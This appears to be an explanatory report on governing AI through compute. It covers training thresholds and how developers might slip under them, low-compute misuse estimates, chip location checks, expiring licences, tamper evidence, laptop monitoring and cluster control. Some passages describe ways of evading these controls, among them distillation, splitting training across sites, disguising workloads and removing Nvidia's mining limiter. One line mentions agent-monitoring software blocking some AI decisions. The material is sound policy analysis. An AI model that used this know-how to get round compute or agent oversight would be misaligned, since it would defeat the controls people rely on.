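Heim and Koessler list other reasons to raise or lower the threshold. If tests show that models above it are harmless, raising it would avoid unnecessary work. Another reason to raise it is that cheaper chips and better algorithms bring smaller companies within its scope, and these companies have less money to spend on compliance. More malicious users or a society slow to adapt would justify lowering it.

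Instead of lowering a general threshold, regulators could set a separate, lower one for a dangerous field, as the executive order did for biology. Heim and Koessler are unsure that this works. Specialised biological tools typically need about a hundred times less compute than general models, so a threshold low enough to cover them would apply to many laboratories. Data quality also matters much more for these tools, so compute is a poorer guide to what they can do.

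### What a count of training compute misses

A model small enough for a good laptop is likely to fall below the EU's threshold however capable it is. By the 6ND formula, a developer would have to train a 27-billion-parameter model on more than 62 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁵ FLOP. That is over a hundred times the amount of text that makes the best use of training compute for a model of that size.

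Lowering the threshold would catch more of these models when developers first train them, but it would do little about fine-tuning. Even the lowest threshold in the table is about 6,000 times the compute of the day-long laptop job described earlier. Scher and colleagues include a separate limit on further training because they accept that nobody can recall open weights. That limit, set at 10²³ FLOP, would prevent large improvements to old models but still allow changes that need little compute.

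Lawmakers could instead add the compute used for fine-tuning to that used to train the original model. An introductory passage of the EU AI Act suggests counting the compute for everything a developer does to improve a model before release, including generating artificial training data. Heim and Koessler would count only the initial training. They argue that fine-tuning adds little to the total, at most 14% in the language models and similar systems they knew of, and that including it would force thousands of people who adapt a model to measure its compute again.

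The same paper cites estimates that improvements after initial training, which may take little extra compute, can be worth a 5-fold to 20-fold increase in training compute. Its figures also date from 2024, before developers spent heavily on teaching models to reason. Scher and colleagues estimate that R1, the reasoning model that DeepSeek built from V3, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, a third more than V3. Both figures are rounded, but they suggest that the later training was no longer negligible.

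When a student model is distilled from a teacher model, the student's training count leaves out the compute used to train the teacher. The EU's broader method would add the compute used to generate the teacher's answers, but the developer may have collected those answers from another company's model and may not know how much compute they took. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the EU, the United States and Britain also have no independent technical means of checking the figures that developers report, or of finding out whether someone used distillation to stay under a threshold.

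Training compute thresholds don't count computation at inference, because the training total is final before anyone uses the model. Qwen3.8 27B scores far higher with its reasoning on than off, but a training threshold would treat both the same because the weights are the same. A regulator could set the threshold according to the model's best performance with plenty of time to reason, but would then have to guess how users might improve it later. Heim and Koessler suggest a safety margin of about a factor of ten for improvements of this kind.

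A developer can also spread training over many small sites, so that each stays below a cluster limit even when the total compute exceeds a training threshold.

### Harmful uses that need very little compute

Some harmful uses of AI need so little compute that a government could not block them without also blocking ordinary work. Puri (2026), a researcher at the American research organisation RAND, tried to quantify this in *Small models, big threats*. His study combines a trend in model sizes, a simulation of harmful campaigns and a comparison with legitimate uses.

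To measure the trend, Puri collected scores for over 5,000 open models from a Hugging Face leaderboard and averaged each model's results on six tests. He then took all the models that had reached a given average by each date and found the size below which the smallest quarter fell. For an average of 35%, that size shrank about tenfold in a year, apparently the year to May 2025. This was a modest standard, since the best model on the leaderboard averaged 52%. Puri acknowledges that developers may tune their models to such tests.

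The trend matters more for who can run a model than for training thresholds. A model one-tenth the size that learns from ten times as much text takes the same amount of compute to train, but it would fit on a much cheaper computer.

Puri then simulated how much compute models of up to 30 billion parameters would need to generate the material for several kinds of harmful campaign. He based the scale of each campaign on past cases of disinformation, email fraud, voice-cloning scams and faked sexual images. He measured how much compute current models need to produce text, images and speech, and ran the simulation many times with different assumptions. He extended the range of results tenfold in each direction to allow for what he had left out.

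A single Nvidia V100 (an old data-centre processor) or Apple M2 Ultra (a chip sold in desktop computers) could handle a large part of each resulting range. Neither chip was subject to export controls. Ten V100s could handle even the upper end of every range, and Puri says they would cost a few thousand dollars second-hand.

He also estimated the compute used in five ordinary business and research tasks. The table converts his estimates to FLOP and adds a range for the two campaigns that are mainly text. That range comes from his assumed model sizes and amounts of text, at 2 FLOP per parameter per token.

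| Task | FLOP |
|---|---|
| Transcribing a day of calls at a 20-seat call centre | 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ |
| Screening a day of email at a company of 1,000 people | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ |
| *Text-based harmful campaigns* | *about 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁸* |
| Recognising objects during four hours of automated driving | 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁷ |
| Predicting the structures of 559 proteins | 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ |
| Training an advertising recommendation system once | 10¹⁸ to 10¹⁹ |

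Puri writes that each of the ordinary tasks needs more compute than any of the campaigns, but by his own figures the call centre needs less than the smallest text campaign. His email estimate also contains a multiplication error. Correcting it raises the total about twelvefold, to 10¹⁶ FLOP, which is within the range for the campaigns.

The overlap is enough for his argument, because if harmful and ordinary uses need similar amounts of compute, a limit low enough to stop the harmful uses will also stop many ordinary ones. A government that wanted to prevent a text campaign by rationing compute would have to ration it for biology laboratories and carmakers too. Training thresholds would not help, because these campaigns use models that are already trained. Even the largest text campaign takes about a ten-thousandth of the 10²² FLOP at which Scher and colleagues would begin monitoring.

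The study is weaker on whether the campaigns would succeed. Puri cites an experiment in which models with as few as 7 billion parameters were more politically persuasive than a human control group, and about as persuasive as many larger models. But he accepts that nobody has fully shown that models under 30 billion parameters are good enough for every campaign he simulated. His calculations also cover only the production of material, and the rest of what a fraud or propaganda effort requires may be harder.

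Puri also did not simulate the harms that compute thresholds mainly exist to prevent. The EU AI Act addresses systemic risks, and Scher and colleagues are concerned with human extinction. A threshold designed for those risks has not failed if it doesn't prevent email fraud. Puri suggests that designing a deadly pathogen might also take very little compute, but he gives no estimate.

He considers the objection that compute limits at least keep harmful campaigns small. He agrees that this matters for threats that grow with scale, such as mass surveillance or swarms of automated drones, but argues that a modest amount of compute may be enough for others. His example is an automated campaign of 50,000 to 100,000 posts that is "thought to have influenced" the Brexit vote. The study does not test whether the campaign changed any votes.

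### Thresholds as a first filter

The best-known case against fixed thresholds is computer scientist Sara Hooker's *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She questioned whether training compute is a good measure of risk and warned that thresholds may soon become obsolete. Results from laptop models since then support her warning, because some models small enough to fall well under the EU's threshold have matched recent frontier models on many tests.

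Heim and Koessler agree that compute is a very crude measure of risk. More compute usually lowers a model's prediction error, which usually means more ability, and more ability usually means more risk, but each link is loose. They reply that Hooker misjudged what thresholds are for. A threshold should only pick out the models that deserve a closer look, and tests of those models should then determine which safeguards they need.

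For that limited purpose, they argue, compute has advantages over other measures. A developer can calculate it before training starts, when there is still time to secure the weights. A cloud company can check it without seeing the developer's code or data. Compute also rises with cost, so a high threshold spares students and small companies. A developer might adjust a model to get a convenient test score, but with the same methods it can't cut training compute without making the model less capable.

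The EU AI Act follows this approach in part. A company whose model was trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP can have the extra duties lifted if it shows that the model does not pose a systemic risk.

This is a good answer to the complaint that thresholds catch harmless models, because later tests can clear them. It is a much weaker answer to the problem of small, efficient models, because if a dangerous model falls below the threshold, nobody is required to run the tests that would reveal the danger. Heim and Koessler say that better algorithms are natural progress, not a way of evading the rules. That distinction matters when deciding whom to punish, but the model is equally dangerous either way. Heim and Koessler also expected the link between compute and risk to weaken gradually, which would give regulators time to adjust.

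A more direct remedy is to define the threshold in effective compute, which adjusts the raw number of operations for the efficiency of the methods. Such a threshold would tighten automatically as methods improved. Heim and Koessler consider effective compute a better guide to risk but much harder to measure. Because estimates of yearly efficiency gains differ widely, a developer and a regulator could reach very different totals for the same training run.

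*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom requested before the state passed SB 53, recommends that policymakers be able to replace compute as the metric as well as change the threshold. The obvious replacement is a test of what a model can do, which would apply equally to large and small models. But nobody can test a model before training it, and Puri notes that a dishonest developer could make a model do badly on the official tests. Someone would also have to decide which of the many small models to test.

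The EU partly solves this by letting the Commission classify a model as a systemic risk even if it falls below the compute threshold, based on criteria such as its size, training data and number of users. This could catch an unusually capable small model. But by the time an open-weight model has many users, many people have probably already downloaded it.

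## How does chip monitoring work, and could it reach consumer devices?

Regulators who apply a compute threshold mostly have to trust the developer's own figures. Chip monitoring could give them independent evidence of where chips are and what they compute. For data-centre chips, inspections already work and location checks are coming into use, but reliable records of what a chip has computed are probably years away.

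Little of this would carry over to laptops. They are far more numerous, are often offline, and run games and video that use the same arithmetic as AI. A government could require controls in all new computers, but old ones would remain in use for years, and whoever ran the controls would gain great power over ordinary people.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates 20 mechanisms on a four-point scale of readiness. "Currently deployable" means working systems exist, and "near-term" means engineers could build the mechanism without new research. "Requires R&D" covers plausible ideas that lack a prototype, and "speculative" covers ideas with no clear way to build them. The ratings come from published work, not from new tests of the hardware.

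### Finding a chip from the speed of its reply

The leading way to locate a chip, described in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, uses a trusted "landmark" server at a known place. The server sends the chip a message, the chip answers with a cryptographic proof of its identity, and the server measures how long the answer took. Because no signal can travel faster than light, that time limits how far away the chip can be.

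Light travels about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre. The message has to go there and back, so a round trip of t milliseconds means that the chip is at most

d = 200 × t / 2 = 100t km

away. A reply within 1 millisecond puts the chip within about 100 km. If a chip that is supposed to be in Kuala Lumpur answers a local server in 5 milliseconds, it is within 500 km and can't be in Shenzhen, which is about 2,500 km away.

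A slow reply doesn't prove that a chip is far away, because indirect cables, busy networks and the chip's own processing all add time. Every extra millisecond adds 100 km to the possible distance. So the method can confirm that a chip is near a server, but it can't prove that it is somewhere forbidden. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates the software version as near-term and cites an estimate that several dozen servers would be enough, at a cost of under $1 million over several years.

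The check works only if the chip is online and its secret key has never left it. It also doesn't show who is using the chip, so a company in China could rent one that is where it should be.

### Nvidia's software and the Chip Security Act

Nvidia already has location software called Fleet Intelligence. Customers install a program on their servers that sends data about each chip to Nvidia's cloud service. According to Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, the software can't disable a chip or change how it works. Jacobs doubted it would do much against smuggling, because at its launch in December 2025 any operator could decline to use it.

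Nvidia made the service generally available for free in May 2026, as Converge Digest's *NVIDIA's New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026) reports. In November, Nvidia began requiring it of Southeast Asian cloud companies that want official partner status, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. On 30 November, it extended the requirement to all "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States.

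TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the software covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, about 0.5% of the 20.2 million AI chips in Epoch AI's count. Nvidia also plans to visit customers' sites after delivery to check that the chips are still there, but it has not disclosed any penalty for breaking the rules.

The evidence is also weaker for older chips. According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), the software runs on the H100's generation and the two after it, but only the two newer generations support cryptographic proof of identity through the service. Nvidia has given no timetable for the new requirement and has not explained how it will verify locations during government audits.

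The Chip Security Act would legally require some form of tracking for exported advanced AI chips. Members of Congress introduced it in May 2025, and a House committee approved it 42 to 0, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* (2025). The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reports that by November 2026 the act was part of the Senate's version of the annual defence bill, though the Trump administration had not endorsed it.

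Support grew that month as Nvidia came under scrutiny for its dealings with Megaspeed and the conduct of its chief executive, Jensen Huang, who resigned and returned within 11 days. In early December, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the last lawmaker whose approval was needed had agreed to include the act in the final defence package. Congress still had to pass the package, but it has passed one every year for half a century.

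The act may not require electronic tracking. A June 2026 version, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), would also accept regular on-site audits, or statements from a trusted American company that it can account for every chip. The Commerce Department would have a year to issue the final rule. The wording that reaches the president may differ, but Eastland also describes the final bill as allowing either location tracking or inventory monitoring.

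Critics fear that any compulsory mechanism would give hackers a new way in. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' proposed Chip Security Act threatens to create new cyber vulnerabilities* makes this objection in its title. But the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* says the act "explicitly forbids" back doors and kill switches.

That reply is slightly too strong. Huizenga's text says that nothing in the act directs the Commerce Department to require a kill switch or anything that would meaningfully undermine a chip's security. This provision doesn't forbid a manufacturer to add one. But the critics' objection is weaker against a location check, which needs only a signed reply, than against a mechanism that can turn a chip off. Huizenga would also have the department study whether later mechanisms might introduce new weaknesses.

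### Licences that expire

Unlike a location check, which only reports a problem, a licence scheme restricts the chip itself. Each chip gets an allowance of computation. When that runs out, the chip slows down or stops unless it receives a new digital licence from a regulator. In one version described by researchers at RAND, an unlicensed chip falls to 1% of its normal speed. They compare this to an Intel product that lets customers pay to unlock features of a processor.

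The most detailed design spreads up to 10,000 small security blocks across a chip, each controlling a piece of circuitry that the chip needs. Each block takes fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up to 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* calls this transistor budget tight, because protecting the blocks against physical attack would take more circuitry.

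The same paper says the mechanism requires R&D. It cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip controls, which would take another four years to become widespread. A programme begun in 2027 would therefore reach most data centres between about 2032 and 2035. The political obstacle may be greater, because whoever issued the licences could shut down another country's computing. Some designs would require several governments to agree before a shutdown, but nobody has worked out the details.

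### Signed records of what a chip computed

To enforce a training threshold, a regulator needs to know how much computation went into a model. Nvidia's H100 chip has some of the parts needed to measure this. Nvidia burns a secret key into each chip at the factory, and the chip uses it to sign reports about its state. The chip also checks that its firmware, the built-in software that controls it, is genuine. Counters on the chip record how many operations it performs and how much data it moves.

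However, Nvidia designed these counters to find faults, not to catch dishonest owners. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes them as the cheapest basis for measuring computation but the weakest against cheating. A stronger design would put the AI chip and a separate monitoring processor inside a sealed enclosure, with all data passing through the monitor. Its inventors are confident that some version would work, though making it physically secure could take several years.

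Another approach is to check the training itself. The developer regularly saves the model's weights and records which data it used between saves. An inspector picks two consecutive saves, repeats the training between them, and checks whether it leads from the first set of weights to the second. The inspector repeats only a small part of the run, but needs access to a computer that both sides trust.

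A complete record can also help show that something did not happen. If a data centre's chips could have performed 10²⁵ operations in a month and verified records account for 95% of that, at most 5 × 10²³ operations could have gone to hidden work. Reducing the unexplained part also reduces the size of the largest model that someone could have trained in secret.

None of this is ready for large training runs. When the paper came out in April 2026, signed reports from Nvidia's chips did not yet cover many GPUs working together.

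### Telling training from inference

Some differences between training and inference are visible from outside the chip. During training, a large group of chips works on one model, exchanges updates at regular intervals and draws a lot of power for weeks. When the same chips run inference for customers, their workload rises and falls with demand. Training BLOOM, a large open model from 2022, used about 3,600 kWh a day, or a continuous 150 kilowatts.

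In one set of tests, software that monitored power, network traffic and chip activity identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* therefore rates the method as deployable now if the operator cooperates. But nobody has systematically tested it against operators who try to disguise their work. Climate simulations and other scientific computing can also draw steady power, and no published study reports how often power monitoring alone would mistake them for AI training.

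The distinction may also become less useful, because when developers teach a model to reason, it spends much of its training time writing answers, which looks like ordinary use.

### Tamper evidence and inspection

Any mechanism inside a chip has to withstand an owner who can open the machine. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that protection doesn't have to be perfect as long as tampering leaves traces. Nuclear inspectors similarly rely on seals that show when someone has opened a container. A government laboratory may be able to tamper with one chip, but tampering with thousands one by one is implausible.

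Inspectors could find tampering on that scale by checking a random sample of chips. If an operator had altered 5% of the chips in a data centre, and inspectors could recognise an altered chip, checking 60 at random would give them about a 95% chance (1 − 0.95⁶⁰) of finding at least one. Inspections could be used today, but they take a lot of staff and can't provide continuous monitoring.

### Why the tools don't transfer to laptops

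Koopmanschap and Barten argue that monitoring chips in a known facility does not become fundamentally harder as dangerous models need less compute, because inspectors monitor each chip individually. If everything else fails, the operator can cut the power to the whole building. But their analysis does not cover consumer hardware, and inspectors have no comparable way to shut down everyone's laptop.

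| Mechanism | Readiness in data centres | Main problem on a laptop |
|---|---|---|
| Location from signal delay | Near-term | The laptop may be offline, and its location says little about its use |
| Expiring licences | Require R&D | Honest owners lose their computers if a renewal fails |
| Signed records of computation | Require R&D | The record would have to cover everything the owner does |
| Power and network patterns | Deployable with the operator's cooperation | One chip has no cluster traffic and draws little power |
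| Inspection and tamper evidence | Inspection deployable; sealed processors require R&D | The machines are in hundreds of millions of homes |

Location matters for export controls because having a chip in the wrong country is itself the violation. A laptop running a dangerous open-weight model is equally dangerous in any country, and its owner can run the model offline. A licence that expires without online renewal could limit offline use, but it would also disable the computer of a ship's doctor or a student with poor internet access.

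A laptop drawing 100 watts all day uses 2.4 kWh, about one fifteen-hundredth of what BLOOM's training used per day. A long gaming session can draw as much power. The chip's activity reveals little more, because 3D graphics, video editing and AI all depend on multiplying large grids of numbers. Many games also run small AI models to sharpen the picture, and video-call software uses them to blur the background, so detecting AI on a laptop would not be evidence of wrongdoing.

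Even a good detector would flag mostly innocent people. Suppose 100 million laptops run a detector that is right 95% of the time, and 10,000 of their owners are doing something forbidden. The detector would flag 9,500 of those owners and about 5 million others, so only about one in 500 flagged laptops would be a real case. An inspector can follow up a false alarm in a data centre by asking the operator for records, but following up the false alarms on laptops would mean searching about 5 million people's computers.

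Complete records would also be less useful. A company runs its expensive AI chips for much of the day, which leaves little time for hidden work, but most laptops sit idle for many hours. To show that nobody fine-tuned a model overnight, the record would have to cover every hour and every program.

Tamper evidence works in data centres because cheating on a large scale means altering many chips, so a random sample is likely to include one of them. Someone who wants to run a dangerous model at home has to alter only one chip, which a random sample would almost certainly miss.

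Laptops have some useful security hardware. Apple's machines and most recent Windows computers can check their system software when they start, and an owner can lock a stolen Mac remotely. These features show that manufacturers could build some of the controls. But owners want these features to work because they protect against thieves. A control on AI would have to restrict the owner, and would have to distinguish between programs that the security hardware now treats alike.

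### The number of machines

Epoch AI counted 20.2 million AI chips worldwide. The market research firm Jon Peddie Research put sales of desktop graphics cards at about 35 million in 2024 alone. IDC counted about 263 million personal computers shipped that year, about 13 times the total stock of AI chips.

These figures count machines rather than computing power, and a typical laptop is far slower than an H100. Most of the 263 million would also run the strongest laptop-sized models poorly, if at all. But a regulator would not know in advance which machines mattered, and more of them would matter as small models improved.

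Inspecting consumer computers by hand would be impractical. If an inspector could examine ten a day for 220 days a year, checking a billion computers once would take about 450,000 inspector-years.

New controls would also not cover the machines people already own. If owners replaced a fifth of all computers every year, about a third of the old ones would still be in use after five years and a tenth after ten. This replacement could begin only after manufacturers had developed the controls and started selling computers with them. Old machines would also remain a risk, because the models that fit on them keep improving.

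### Two attempts to control gaming cards

The United States has already restricted exports of some consumer hardware. In October 2023 it widened its export controls, and the RTX 4090 came under the same control numbers as advanced AI chips, as PC Gamer's *US senator announces a bill requiring geotracking in high end GPUs* notes. Nvidia responded with the RTX 4090 D, a slightly slower version for China that stayed within the limit.

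Smugglers still obtained some of the faster chips despite the controls. According to Tom's Hardware, the non-profit C4ADS traced shipments of restricted processors through Southeast Asia between 2022 and 2025. The shipments included Nvidia's AD102 series, the chip family used in the RTX 4090 and several professional cards.

The original Chip Security Act would have gone further by requiring location tracking in these cards. It identified covered chips by their export-control numbers, and Tom's Hardware's *U.S. inks bill to force geo-tracking tech for high-end gaming* lists the RTX 4090 and RTX 5090 among the products affected. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (July 2025) kept that definition.

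Huizenga's 2026 version exempts every chip inside the United States, as well as chips not designed or marketed for AI data centres, which appears to cover gaming cards. Congress had considered tracking a few expensive consumer products sold abroad, then moved away from the idea. Export controls can keep a particular card out of a country's shops, though some still get in, but they don't monitor how people use cards already sold.

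Nvidia's attempt to control how people used its gaming cards is a closer parallel. In February 2021, cryptocurrency miners were buying so many cards that gamers couldn't find them. Nvidia released the RTX 3060 with a limiter that detected the calculations used to mine Ethereum and cut the mining speed by about half. It added the limiter to other models that May.

Within weeks of the limiter's first release, Nvidia accidentally published software that removed it from the RTX 3060. By May 2022, a mining company was offering software that it said restored full speed. Ethereum stopped using mining that September, and Nvidia removed the limiter the following month.

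Nvidia had unusually good conditions. It controlled the chip, the firmware and the official software, and it only had to detect one well-known calculation. A limit on dangerous AI would have to recognise many models and separate harmful uses from harmless ones. Still, the limiter did slow miners for a while, and Nvidia was protecting its sales to gamers, not public safety. A legal mandate with more money behind it might hold for longer, but a failure after 15 months would be much more serious if the restriction were meant to prevent a catastrophe.

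### The case for monitoring everyone

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gives the best-known argument for accepting very intrusive monitoring. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most balls drawn so far have been beneficial or mixed, but one might be a technology that destroys the civilisation that invents it. He asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear weapon in a kitchen from common materials. Physics happened to make it difficult, but nobody knew that in advance.

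Bostrom argues that present societies could not survive such an invention. Police can't reliably stop crimes before they happen, countries can't reliably solve problems that require all of them to cooperate, and among billions of people a few would want to cause destruction even if they suffered greatly for it. If a billion people were able to cause it and one in 10 million wanted to, there would be 100 attackers. Police with a 99% chance of stopping each one would still have a 63% chance of missing at least one.

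Bostrom therefore describes a system that could stop almost all of them. Everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software monitors the recordings, and officers intervene when it detects something suspicious. He argues that a society facing such a technology might have to choose between extreme surveillance and devastation, but he does not claim that his hypothesis is true or that the world should build this system.

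Monitoring every laptop would be less intrusive than this, and the same reasoning could justify it if a model on a laptop let one person kill millions. But nobody has shown that any current laptop model makes that possible. A model can supply instructions, but making a pathogen also takes materials, equipment and skill. If those remain hard to get, controlling them would be a far less intrusive way to prevent the same harm. Monitoring would also have to cover almost every laptop, because one country that refused to take part could supply unmonitored computers to everyone else.

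### Computers that check their own programs

Verified hardware might enforce a rule by running large AI computations only if a trusted authority had digitally signed the program. The check would happen inside the machine, so the chip would not need to send anyone the owner's files, questions or other activity.

People already accept a similar restriction on iPhones and games consoles, which normally run only software that their makers have approved, and most owners hardly notice. A government could limit the rule to powerful AI chips and leave ordinary processors free to run anything. If the danger were decades away, manufacturers would also have time to develop the hardware carefully, and people would be replacing their computers anyway.

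However, the exemption for ordinary processors would leave a large gap, because one with fast memory can run a trained model reasonably well. Closing that gap would mean controlling general-purpose computers. Programmers, scientists and hobbyists would then need approval to run the programs they write and change every day. They can now avoid the restrictions on a phone or console by buying an ordinary computer, but a universal rule would remove that option.

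Signing programs would also not control which models they run, since the same approved software can run a harmless model or a dangerous one. To distinguish them, the authority would have to approve the model's weights too, including every version fine-tuned at home. It could do this without seeing people's conversations, but it would learn which models they wanted to run. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes perfect privacy and perfect verification as "fundamentally in tension", and every privacy-preserving design it covers gives up some certainty.

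Abuse of power is a harder problem than privacy because better engineering can't solve it. An authority that can decide which AI programs run could also block encryption tools, a rival party's software or a newspaper's research. Sastry and colleagues warn that corrupt or oppressive policymakers could misuse even a register of data-centre chips. A register of laptops would list private citizens, and the few countries that design the chips would probably control the system. People elsewhere would then depend on a foreign government for permission to run programs on their own computers.

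The burden would also fall mostly on people who pose no danger. A data-centre chip can cost tens of thousands of dollars, so even an expensive security system adds little to its price. The same system would raise the price of a $500 laptop by a larger percentage, and the laptop's owner would also face disruption when a licence server failed or the software wrongly flagged a game as a weapon.

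## What does control of large computing clusters still achieve?

Governments that don't control laptops can still get early warning of new dangers by monitoring large computing clusters. The most capable models will probably keep appearing in big data centres, so officials can learn what a new model does before cheaper machines can run similar ones. On hacking, where testers have measured the delay closely, the best open-weight model of mid-2026 was four to seven months behind the closed models. That is long enough to fix a lot of software, but probably not to prepare a country for a pandemic. Some supporters of hardware controls therefore want governments to preserve the ability to stop training altogether, before better algorithms make that impossible.

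### Why new abilities appear in large clusters first

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025) describes the effects of getting more capability from each dollar spent on training. Training a model to classify a standard set of images with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The cost fell because chips became cheaper and algorithms improved.

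Savings like these let more people afford to train a model with a given ability (the access effect). They also let developers train a more capable model on the same budget (the performance effect), which helps the biggest spenders too. Suppose a large company is the first to train a model with some dangerous ability. By the time a smaller company can afford to do the same, the large one may have reached a second, more dangerous ability. Individuals get the first ability later still.

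The capability formula that Ho, Denain and colleagues used gives a rough idea of the wait. Suppose one developer trains with R times as much compute as another, and better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of r each year for both. The smaller developer then reaches each ability after a delay, in years, of

delay = log(R) / log(r).

A developer with a hundredth of the leader's compute is 4.2 years behind if r is 3, and 2.6 years behind if r is 6. The delay stays the same if neither budget changes. It grows if the leader's budget grows faster, as Pilz and colleagues say it has historically.

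All this depends on extra compute continuing to make models more useful. By the early 2000s, software could identify handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy, which left little for any amount of compute to improve. Once the leaders reach such a ceiling, everyone else catches up. Pilz and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that most uses of AI are still far from a technical ceiling, but a dangerous ability could have a practical ceiling. If a model can already explain every step a novice can carry out, a better model will not make the novice more dangerous.

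The argument also assumes that all developers benefit from the same efficiency improvements. In practice, large companies keep some methods secret, which extends their lead. But if a small group found the kind of method Byrnes has in mind, which would need radically less compute, a new ability could appear first on unmonitored hardware. Specialised biological models are already an exception to the argument, because they can take little compute to train.

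Monitoring a data centre also doesn't reveal a danger that nobody has tested for. A developer that tests its models poorly may learn what they can do only after the public has them.

The assumption that people use only the models they train themselves is the most clearly wrong, because laptop owners run models that companies trained in data centres and then published. How long laptop owners wait for new capabilities therefore depends mainly on how far those companies trail the leaders and when they publish their models.

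Developers need data centres to train even laptop-sized models, so controlling large clusters gives governments some influence over what runs on laptops. Such controls can affect which models people will be able to download next year, but not the ones they already have.

### The advantage of running many copies

Whoever controls a large cluster can also run far more copies of a model. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), a report by Britain's AI Security Institute, each attempt to break into a simulated company network could use up to 100 million tokens. A good laptop can run a 27-billion-parameter model at about 37 tokens a second at most, so it would take a month to produce that many.

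The true time would probably be shorter, because totals like this usually include input, such as program files and the results of commands. A laptop processes input faster than it generates output, since it can process many input tokens each time it fetches the weights from memory. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a later test in which OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra typically used 73.1 million tokens in 15.4 hours. That is about 1,300 tokens a second, so either most of them were input or several copies were running at once.

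A large developer can run tens of thousands of such jobs at once. In August 2026, about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. If each agent processed 100 million tokens in a month, the laptop would need about 2,600 years to write as many tokens as all of them combined.

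Pilz and colleagues argue that this advantage could help defenders even if better models brought little further benefit. A company with a large cluster could search far more software for flaws than an attacker with one computer. But the attacker may need only one flaw that the defenders missed, or one they found but a hospital has not yet patched. Companies also have to choose to use their computing power this way. In a sample week in July, Anthropic used about 6% of its computing power for AI research and development on safety work of any kind.

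Attackers who want more speed can rent faster hardware. AISI estimates that, at the developers' advertised prices, a 100-million-token run costs $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, compared with about $85 for Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. A thousand runs with DeepSeek V4 Pro would cost about $1,200, which many criminals could afford.

However, the rented servers are in data centres, where governments can require customer checks and cut off access. Pilz and colleagues count this among the benefits of overseeing large clusters, because it lets a government respond quickly when somebody uses many copies of a model to cause harm. A company can monitor agents on this scale, at least when they are its own. According to Anthropic's figures, reported by Mint, its software checked more than a billion agent decisions in August before the agents carried them out, and blocked about one in 47,000.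 A company that only rents out chips sees much less of what its customers do.

Limiting the number of copies would also do little about harms that need only one copy, such as many of the fraud and propaganda campaigns that Puri simulated.

### How much time defenders get

Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), calls the time lag between frontier models and widely available ones an "adaptation buffer", during which people know what attackers will soon be able to do with AI and can prepare for it. Heim and Pilz, in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, call the same interval a critical period and want leading companies to warn governments when it begins.

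AISI measured the buffer for hacking by matching each of two open-weight models to the closed model it most resembled. It gave the models 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, with five attempts at each. It also had them attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines. AISI estimates that the full 32-step attack would take a human expert about 20 hours.

| Open-weight model | Test | Comparable closed model | Lag |
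|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Simulated network | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Simulated network | Worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |

AISI's headline figure of four to seven months is down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. On the simulated network, DeepSeek's model did worse than a closed model that was seven months older and not the best of its day, so the headline figure doesn't describe that result. AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it has few such networks. It also can't tell whether a model stopped because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of a long task.

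Later measurements suggest that the lag depends on the task. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, six to seven months behind on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability. The British institute and its American counterpart tested whether Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could turn known flaws in the Chrome browser into working attacks. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the model beat GLM-5.2 but failed the hardest levels.

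GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro are far too large to run on a laptop, so laptop owners will probably get abilities like theirs later than people with servers. But a criminal group can afford a few servers, so defenders can't assume they have until laptops can run such models.

Toner suggests using the time to help power companies and other essential services improve their security, to build the best available models into defensive software, and to plan for recovery from a major attack. Against biological attacks, she suggests screening DNA orders, improving disease monitoring and stockpiling protective equipment. She says she is no expert in either field and offers these only as a sketch. A software company with early access to a frontier model could find and fix many flaws in half a year, but replacing the old systems that run a power grid would probably take much longer.

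Control of large clusters helps lengthen the buffer in two ways. Governments can delay when a capability becomes widely available, for instance by limiting which developers get enough chips to copy it. They can also recognise the capability sooner by testing models while only the developers have them. Toner thought in 2025 that the buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens, because tests had given a clear forecast of that ability.

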